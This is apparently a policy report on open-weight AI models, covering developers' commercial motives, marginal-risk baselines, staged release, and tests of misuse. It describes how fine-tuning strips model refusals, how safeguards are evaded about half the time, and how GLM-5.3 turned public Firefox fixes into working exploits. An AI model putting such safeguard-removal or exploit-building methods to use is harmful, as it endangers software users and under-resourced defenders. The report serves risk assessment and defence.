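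Closed developers spend much of their income on chips for training, many of them Nvidia's, so the newsletter goes too far in treating every dollar of their profit as lost chip demand. Nvidia gains more clearly from having many customers instead of a few very large ones, especially since Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

Nvidia's Nemotron models also advertise its hardware. A developer that copies Nvidia's 4-bit training of Nemotron 3 Ultra will want chips that handle 4-bit arithmetic well. Nvidia hosts *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that credits open-source software with lowering costs and giving American engineers a shared foundation. Some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The letter may be right, but Nvidia has an interest in its argument because it sells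 chips for running free models.

Anyone who downloads Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December, still needs a server to run it. Amazon rents servers by the hour and sells model access by the token. Other cloud companies can host Ergo too, so Amazon pays the whole cost of training but gets only part of the benefit.

Amazon could have relied on other companies' free models, since Bedrock already offers DeepSeek's. Training its own model gives Amazon something to sell to customers who won't use Chinese models, and protects it if Chinese developers follow Alibaba and stop publishing their best work. Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro when Amazon released it, but it may not need to be the best open model for Amazon to profit from it. Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it earns money from closed models too.

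### Mistral and OpenAI

Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Mistral sells to European companies and governments, some of which want to run AI on their own machines without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. Being able to keep a copy of the model is part of why these customers buy. Mistral can charge for installing, adapting and hosting a model even though the model is free. This business is much smaller than Amazon's, and Mistral still needs investors to pay for large training runs.

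OpenAI risked less by releasing gpt-oss. It presented the models in August 2025 as a complement to its paid services and as a way to spread AI built in the United States. GPT-5, released two days later, stayed closed, so customers who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it. Companies that could not send their data to an outside service could run gpt-oss themselves. These companies were unlikely to buy access anyway, so OpenAI lost few sales.

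### Whether openness helps a developer buy compute

*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* weighs the higher short-run revenue from closing a model against the benefits of wider adoption. Outside developers customise an open model for their own products, and its owner can learn from what they do. Lambert gives a similar account of the Chinese companies. In his July essay on K3, he wrote that they first published models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks their main goal, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, is to build the best model they can.

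Users of an open model help pay for its developer's chips only if they become customers. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on R&D in the first half of 2026, so revenue could cover at most 40% of that spending, and the rest had to come from investors or savings. Open releases may help a start-up raise this money by making it better known, but they may also worry investors, because any host is free to sell the same product.

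*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that corporate sponsorship, which worked well for open-source operating systems and cloud software, is breaking down for the largest AI models because they cost so much to train. The releases of 2026 suggest that it had not broken down yet, since K3 and Qwen3.8 were both larger than any open model their developers had published before.

These cases refute the claim that higher costs always force developers to close their models. They cannot show whether openness has given any developer more compute, because no one can observe how Moonshot AI, for example, would have fared over the same period with closed models. Start-ups that published their weights and then ran out of money also attract less attention than those that survived. Developers' stated reasons for their release decisions are also hard to take at face value. Zuckerberg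 stressed safety when Meta was becoming more closed and the concentration of power when it was reopening, and each argument suited Meta's commercial position at the time. Comparing how much similar start-ups raised before and after they changed their release policies would be more informative, but few have changed policy so far.

### Do open weights slow investment in compute?

After K3's launch, Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that people who want faster AI progress support them. OpenAI sells closed models, though Lambert says Ball personally supports open ones.

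Lambert thinks Ball is right about the economics. He describes two ways strong open models could slow the growth of compute. Competition from them lowers closed developers' profit margins, which leaves less money for training the next model. It also lowers what investors expect these companies to be worth, which makes it harder for them to raise money.

How large the first effect is depends on how much demand grows when prices fall:

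gross profit = (price − cost of serving) × tokens sold

Suppose a closed developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 serving them, for a gross profit of $6. If an open competitor forces its price down to $7, its profit per million tokens falls to $3, and it must sell twice as many tokens to earn as much as before. If sales grow by only half, its gross profit falls by 25%, but it needs 50% more compute to serve its customers. Open weights can therefore reduce the money available for frontier training while increasing total demand for chips, so Ball's argument is compatible with Nvidia's enthusiasm for open models.

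Lambert welcomes the slowdown. He argues that cheaper models spread through the economy faster, that weaker closed developers have less power over the economy, and that society gets more time to deal with new capabilities. He doubts that the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies, and he still wants American companies to make the best models. Lambert used to build open models at Ai2, so he isn't a neutral judge either. Someone who expects great benefits from more capable AI could accept all of his reasoning and still regret the slowdown.

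List prices provide a partial test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compared Moonshot AI's new prices with those of two American competitors. The table adds the standard prices for Qwen4-Max and Muse Spark 1.2.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 |
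| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since November | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch, open since October | $1.25 | $4.25 |

Closed models also create price competition. Alibaba charges less than half as much for output from its closed flagship as Moonshot AI does for output from K3.1 Pro, and Meta set its low price before it had published any Muse Spark weights. Both companies can subsidise their models from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic would still face price competition from them if every developer stopped publishing weights.

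Anthropic charges twice as much for Opus 5.5 as Moonshot AI does for K3.1 Pro, although the models scored 58 and 55 on Artificial Analysis' index. At least some customers pay a high premium for a small lead on benchmarks, or for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT, said in an MIT Sloan article that the difference in benchmark scores is too small for most organisations to need to pay six times as much. If more buyers agreed, margins would fall further.

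Calculating margins from these prices also requires the cost of serving each model, which depends on its size and on how busy the servers are. The most useful evidence would be a closed developer's gross margin on each product before and after an open model of similar quality appeared. If the margin fell on routine coding, where open models are strong, but not on tasks where they trail badly, that would support Ball's argument.

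The broader figures show no sign of a collapse in investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, the year after DeepSeek-R1 made strong open reasoning models widely available. Rents for the newest chips also rose sharply, so buyers were competing for compute rather than cutting back. These figures cannot rule out that spending would have grown even faster without open models.

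Investors' essays on open models need to be read with particular care. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz treats open models' large share of tokens on OpenRouter as a sign of where developers find value, but their share of spending there is probably much smaller, which would leave developers of closed models with most of the revenue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a larger mistake in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* by presenting Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens as a share of all AI usage. The firm invests in start-ups that build products on AI models, and cheaper models raise those start-ups' profits.

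Distillation complicates the argument for both sides. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi points out that if open-weight developers do rely on distilling closed models, closed developers are paying for much of the development of both. Anything that cut closed developers' spending on new models would then slow progress in open models too, after a delay of several months. Open-weight developers that train on their own models' attempts at tasks, as Moonshot AI increasingly does, would be less affected, but they would have to pay for more of the compute themselves.

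## The theory of marginal risk and the arguments over release

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a broad consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. People who accept this principle still disagree about particular releases because they compare them with different alternatives. If developers compare each new model only with the last open one, nearly every release looks safe even while the total danger grows. Open models trail closed ones by months, and this delay can offset the growing danger, but only if defenders use the time to repair real systems.

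### Six steps, applied to one threat

Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk with a six-step method adapted from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to plan defences.

| Step | What the analyst must establish |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model |
| Existing risk | How much harm they can do without open models |
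| Existing defences | What already limits that harm, from spam filters to criminal law |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given the existing risk and defences |
| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt, perhaps with the same models |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would have to be true for the conclusion to hold |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the web. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models increase it.

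One threat they analyzed themselves is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The attackers range from lone hackers to states. They were dangerous before open models existed, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to close them all. Free tools have also helped them for years, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Companies defend themselves by running the same tools on their own code, paying outsiders who report flaws, and layering their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

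At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. They also doubted that a closed model would have stopped such users. Security engineers routinely look for flaws too, so a developer that monitors requests cannot easily tell which come from attackers. At the fifth step they were fairly optimistic, since defenders can add language models to their fuzzers and have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

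That verdict, from February 2024, rested on three assumptions listed at the sixth step: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, defenders would invest in using them, and more capable models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. All three look weaker in late 2026. Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across the major operating systems and browsers, and five months later the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Someone repeating the analysis today could keep much of the first three steps but reach a different verdict at the fourth.

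The method does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, even in 2024, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editors and face-swapping programs had long made such images possible, but users could fine-tune open image generators to depict a specific person, and many of these models ran on a phone. Closed services could at least filter requests. The images had already harmed people in several documented cases, and plausible defences, such as taking down the images and the fine-tuned models, were hard to apply everywhere.

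Kapoor and colleagues did not present the six steps as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. The method does not show how to weigh added risk against added benefit, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

### How small increases add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose each of ten releases adds 5% to the capability available to attackers. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the total after ten releases is

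1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

or 63% above the starting level. Harm may also rise suddenly rather than smoothly. If a certain attack becomes practical once capability is 50% above the starting level, the first eight releases (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48) do not make it possible and the ninth (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55) does. The ninth developer's comparison with the eighth model would look exactly like everyone else's.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as more dangerous models are released. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

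Competition can make the drift worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* treats marginal risk as a generally sensible measure, but reports that some companies now allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Suppose company A relaxes a safeguard because B has done so, and B then cites A's decision to relax another. Each can show that it added almost nothing to the risk, yet both end up with weaker safeguards than either would have chosen at the start. GovAI lists baselines that competitors' decisions would not shift, such as the state of the world at a fixed earlier date.

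A blunter online post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI developers to a laboratory that makes pathogens more dangerous and has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The laboratory's managers should not feel better because other laboratories are just as careless, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would lead to the same conclusion. Each laboratory is a separate source of accidents, so adding an eleventh to ten others raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 9.6% to 10.5%. Open models differ when they duplicate one another, because a second model with the same abilities as the first, and no easier to use, gives attackers little that they lacked. The analogy is strongest for releases that bring in new attackers or new abilities.

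The marginal approach also has a practical defence. Blocking the tenth release in the example would leave the previous nine in circulation, with capability still 55% above the starting level, and would deprive everyone of the tenth model's benefits. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what one release does, but a poor measure of whether a whole series of releases has gone too far.

### Absolute limits and distance from the frontier

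The usual reply is to judge absolute risk as well, which is the total harm possible with a model regardless of what else is available. OpenAI accepts this in its gpt-oss paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the marginal risk of gpt-oss was small, but warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump in risk from any one of them.

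They therefore also considered OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches this threshold when it gives novices enough additional help to create known biological threats. The threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model. In the example, a developer with an absolute limit 50% above the starting level would have stopped at the ninth release, however small that step was.

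An absolute limit also has a weakness if developers consult it only at the last moment. By the ninth release, attackers already have a model almost as good as the next one, so withholding the next one prevents little. The limit is more useful as an early warning, because a government that sees open models approaching it can strengthen defences several releases in advance.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, combines both kinds of judgement. It bases the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them should undergo the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that equals them needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance. One well below them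 needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and the open-source community.

Used alone, this scale would bring back the moving baseline. An open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have warranted heavy scrutiny in April 2026, but the same model could fall into a lighter category once closed developers had moved far enough ahead. Lighter treatment for trailing models also suits Z.ai's business, because Z.ai usually trails the closed frontier. The rule makes more sense if defenders use the stronger closed models, because the distance between open and closed models then measures defenders' advantage over attackers.

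Tse and colleagues partly correct for the drift with "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biology and cyber attack. Under their proposal, a developer would suspend any release that crosses one, regardless of what competing models can do. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed developer can assess the system it intends to run, including its filters and monitoring, but an open developer has to assess the most dangerous version that a well-funded team could build from the weights. They also want developers to review periodically whether releases that were each acceptable have together changed the risk.

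Few developers produce the evidence that either approach requires. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's evaluation criteria, and most met none.

### Which baseline is right?

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into a company without AI and a 32% chance with the best existing open model. With a stronger closed model, the chance is 50% if the safeguards never block the attacker, 10% if they always do, and 30% on average if the attacker gets past them half the time. The table shows how much two possible new open models would add, one that raises the chance to 35% and one that equals the closed model at 50%.

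| Compared with | Chance before release | Added by a model that gives 35% | Added by a model that gives 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best existing open model | 32% | 3 points | 18 points |
| A closed model whose safeguards hold | 10% | 25 points | 40 points |
| A closed model as attackers misuse it | 30% | 5 points | 20 points |

The weaker new model looks almost harmless against two of the baselines and alarming against the third. The model that equals the closed frontier shows a large increase against all three. Disputes over the baseline therefore matter most for models that trail the frontier, which include nearly all open releases so far.

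Comparing an open model with a closed model whose safeguards hold is useful for a developer deciding between publishing the weights and selling access through an API. But it doesn't reflect an attacker's options well, because strong open models are already available and safeguards sometimes fail. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. Less skilled attackers would presumably fail more often, and the developer of a closed model can suspend an account partway through an attack.

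Wallace and colleagues used two of the three baselines for gpt-oss, comparing it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the closed model by deception or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. If real attackers get less than that, the comparison understates what gpt-oss adds. The comparison with open models probably overstates it, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks but not the competing models, and so underestimated what attackers could already build. In the cyber tests, the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so including refusals in the baseline made almost no difference.

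*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, proposes a separate baseline for each group that a release affects, namely the best substitute that group can actually obtain. Analysts should identify the groups, list the substitutes open to each, estimate how much the new model adds within a stated period, and judge the release on the results for all groups together. A state intelligence service may have its own models or be good at evading safeguards, a criminal group may rely on the previous generation of open models, and a novice may get nothing useful from a closed service. This method settles the comparison for a single release, but judging a series of releases still requires a fixed starting date.

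### The case for restriction

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes the case Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made for keeping dangerous models out of circulation. They argue that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some groups would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. A single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. The three men therefore want to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that people could misuse catastrophically, and strengthen the safeguards on models in use.

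Open weights conflict with that plan. A developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw open weights once they are published, which favours waiting when the danger is uncertain and the evidence is improving. People can also remove an open model's safeguards. Stephen Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed, and says that current protections fail after dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

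Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders. A criminal can try a new model the day it is released, whereas a hospital must find its vulnerable equipment, test a fix and install it without interrupting care.

Toner accepts most of this argument but rejects its conclusion. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A rule aimed at the frontier has to cover only a few companies with huge data centres. A rule against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people as that ability becomes cheaper, eventually including anyone with a good gaming computer. Enforcement would require increasingly invasive surveillance and would still become less effective.

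Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan make a similar reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restriction gains a few months at most, and that relying on it alone is fragile because one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat it. They note that society adapted to fuzzers and other tools that find flaws far better than people can, partly because defenders had them too. They also concede that the spread of internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that AI might do the same.

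These replies are strong arguments against a permanent ban but much weaker ones against a delay, since even a few months could prevent serious harm if defenders used the time well. Toner herself supports limited efforts to postpone the spread of dangerous abilities.

### The case for openness

In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Kevin Xu defend open models on grounds of competition, transparency and independence. They wrote it in June 2026, days after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A foreign company that relied on those models lost access through no fault of its own, but could have kept working if it had downloaded open weights instead.

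The counterargument is that this independence diminishes over time, because the owner of a downloaded model still depends on some developer for the next one. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed shows that the supply can stop. Even so, an organisation that already has a good enough model is in a much stronger position than one whose supplier can cut it off overnight.

On transparency, Lambert and Xu repeat a software proverb, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The proverb applies less well to models, because nobody can read weights like source code or correct the copies already in circulation. If many products use the same few open models, they may all share a flaw. Outside researchers have nevertheless learned things that developers needed to know. According to the start-up Thinking Machines, open weights allowed researchers to discover how shallow safeguards are. Researchers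 found, for example, that they could stop a model from refusing requests by changing a single direction in its internal calculations.

One argument for open release is that competition from open models limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, as Linux once limited what Microsoft could charge. Kapoor and colleagues agree that open weights help companies that build products with models, but doubt that they do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing capacity.

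Lambert also argues that more people should have a say in how AI develops, because he thinks any one company is very likely to have trouble controlling the world's most important technology safely. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed developer decides alone what behaviour is acceptable in a model that millions of people use. A supporter of restriction can reply that publishing weights also gives power to people who are accountable to no one. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on what the model can do. Releasing a model that can write contracts or translate documents takes power from a few companies at little risk, but nobody becomes freer when a release helps more people attack power grids.

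Open models need to be good to provide most of these benefits, but they do not need to equal the best closed ones. A university can study a six-month-old model, and a company can use one to negotiate a lower price. The most serious dangers, however, come from abilities that defenders have not had time to prepare for. This difference is the main appeal of a middle position, in which developers publish strong models some months after closed models reach the same level.

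### What defenders must do within the lag

Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". UK AISI describes the lag in cyber capability as time for defenders to prepare, and Lambert calls it a natural buffer. Lambert thinks the harm would have been relatively minor if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos, but he accepts that an open model truly alone at the frontier would pose serious risks.

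The idea belongs to a wider strategy that Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe as reducing the harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. For the lag to be long enough, defenders have to finish before attackers can begin:

time to notice + time to build a defence + time to install it < lag + time attackers need to use the model

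Suppose the lag is four months, or about 17 weeks, and attackers can use the open model at once. If defenders take three weeks to recognise the new ability and eight to find and repair the flaws it exposes, they have six weeks left to install the repairs. That is plenty for a web browser that updates itself, but too short for a hospital that can update its equipment only once every 13 weeks. With a lag of seven months, the hospital would have 19 weeks, which is enough.

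Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found software flaws, but the software makers still had to repair them, and their customers had to install the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan regard programmes that give defenders early access as important but insufficient. They also want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get help, because many of these lack the staff to defend themselves.

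Closed developers must also keep attackers out while defenders work, because the lag is close to zero for anyone who can reliably evade a closed model's safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates three quantities that people often treat as one: the lag between releases, the time a particular attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and the time before protection is in place. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only the first. The paper also notes that one announcement about defensive work reported progress in receiving and prioritising cases but gave no repair times or measure of harm prevented.

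The buffer is less convincing for biological threats. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing a universal flu vaccine. Governments could perhaps introduce screening within months, but a new vaccine may take many years. The online essay *Some thoughts on open-source AI* argues that the underlying problem is that human bodies are vulnerable, change very little and can't simply be patched. It favors having open models lag by a year or two.

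Forecasting can make the buffer longer without delaying any release. If researchers can see that an ability is coming, preparation can begin before even a closed model has it. The buffer then runs from the forecast to the first dangerous open model, which could be much longer than the lag on benchmarks. Toner thought in 2025 that this was already possible for models that help novices make known pathogens. A forecast helps only if someone acts on it, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at this. Preparing requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies takes one decision.

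### Thinking Machines' staged release

In July 2026 Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposed a procedure that would tie release to this preparation. The procedure calls for assessing both the model and the defences of the society that receives it. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports.

A developer might first give a small group of vetted defenders access to a capable model through a monitored API, so they can find and repair weaknesses. Selected defenders could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal calculations. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this intermediate stage. Still, the stage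 preserves many of the benefits of openness while the developer remains in control.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggests that some weights might go only to verified users. Weights shared this way can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Hosted fine-tuning avoids such leaks because users never receive the weights.

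Thinking Machines did not need the full procedure for its own model, Inkling, which was behind the frontier. It mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open models. After internal, external and fine-tuning tests, it concluded that this was unlikely, partly because defenders already faced open models at least as capable. This is a fair marginal argument for one release, but every developer behind the leader can make it, so it does not limit the total risk from open releases.

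Staged release matters most for the first open developer to reach a dangerous ability, because once an equally capable model is available to download, delaying a second one gives defenders hardly any extra time. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 suggests that leading open developers can accept such delays. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

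Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should halt it, or how to measure society's readiness. For cyber attacks, a useful measure would be the share of exposed systems that have been patched against the flaws the model can find. A developer could withhold the weights until that share passed a level chosen in advance. Counting the flaws that defenders had found would be easier, but attackers can exploit a known flaw until someone fixes it.

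## Controlled tests and recorded incidents of misuse

Tests of open-weight models have found a steep rise in hacking ability within about a year. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that gpt-oss, even after extra training for hacking, could not break into any of five simulated networks without hints. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six consecutive Firefox releases. Records of real misuse are much harder to interpret, because a developer can watch for misuse of a closed model but not of a downloaded one.

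### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. These tests provide little information about what attackers could do after training the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues instead used worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model for harmful tasks before release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for chip time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

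The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, partly by having it practice using a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

Four of the biology tests had human expert baselines. The table compares the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 and the open-weight models of mid-2025.

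| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that people seldom write down | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
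| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in procedures that are not online | Set by 12 scientists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and the browser, so an attacker could get much of it without specialist training data.

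Training the model for hacking improved its ability very little. It did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live network.

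gpt-oss failed mostly because it lost track of time limits, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. A developer that makes later releases better at long tasks in general also removes the weaknesses that made gpt-oss poor at hacking.

OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk beyond existing models. Wallace and colleagues listed reasons their tests could have missed some of the danger. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and did not restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some scores had error margins several points wide, and most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

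The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, but in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss, it began treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that threshold.

### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Transformer reports that since the weights became public, other people have made hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. OpenAI had expected this and tested for it, so these versions do not contradict its conclusion. However, that conclusion covered only one model and the alternatives available in August 2025.

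Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company then delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work because it considered the model so capable at hacking. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests the harder task of developing attacks from such flaws.

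The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI and Irregular used different simulated networks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the improvement precisely. But a developer repeating OpenAI's comparison today would have to use GLM-5.3 as a baseline, and a model like gpt-oss would add almost nothing to what attackers can already download.

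### Turning Firefox's security fixes into attacks

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix appears in public source code before users receive the update. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still running. Few attackers could exploit the gap in the past, because developing an attack from a fix took considerable time and expertise.

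*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours to work. The model produced a working attack every time, the fastest in 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. Each attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

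Firefox has several layers of protection, so reading the published fixes was not enough to break the newest versions. Those attacks also relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release on 27 October. Anyone repeating the attack today would need to find another flaw to replace it, so the experiment does not show that every future version can be broken for $1,000.

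The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. If the same preparation were used for a year of weekly releases, at $1,000 for each additional version, the average would fall to about $2,800. An organised criminal group could afford either amount.

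GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on that attempt too. Ament and colleagues do not think this shows that Chrome is safe, since an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the two results show how much the outcome depends on the target.

A working exploit is also only one part of an attack, as Nathan Lambert points out about the Firefox result in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The attacker still has to get the victim to visit the page, steal files that are worth something, and avoid being caught while using them.

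### How much time defenders have left

The adaptation buffer has largely run out for attacks on the patch gap, because GLM-5.3 is already available to download. Defenders now have much less time to install each patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports Verizon's estimate that companies took a median of 43 days to repair critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), by Anthropic's Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, gives figures for Windows and for two well-known attacks that predate such models.

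| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 builds an attack from published Firefox repairs | 12 to 48 hours |
| Mozilla releases its next regular update | About a week |
| Windows' automatic service has offered a patch to 90% of a company's devices | 7 days |
| The same service forces devices to restart | Day 11 |
| A public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw appeared (2023) | About two weeks |
| The median company has repaired a critical flaw | 43 days |
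| The WannaCry attack followed Microsoft's patch (2017) | 59 days |

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, so a company that took 43 days to install the patch would have been protected with 16 days to spare. If an attacker had needed only two days, the same company would have been exposed for 41 days. Even a Firefox user who installs every update immediately could be exposed for up to five days if Mozilla publishes a fix just after one weekly release and an attacker has a working exploit two days later, because the user can't install the fix until the next release.

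Some attackers already work at this speed. An employee of the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build an exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then use it against government customers. The account does not identify the attacker's tools, so it is evidence about how much time defenders have, not about open weights.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, shorten the time between test versions and full releases, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they address. A browser maker can do this fairly easily, but the maker of a hospital scanner may have to wait for a maintenance window. Keeping the scanner's source code secret also gives less protection than before, because AI models are getting better at reconstructing readable code from compiled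 programs.

### Closed models can do the same

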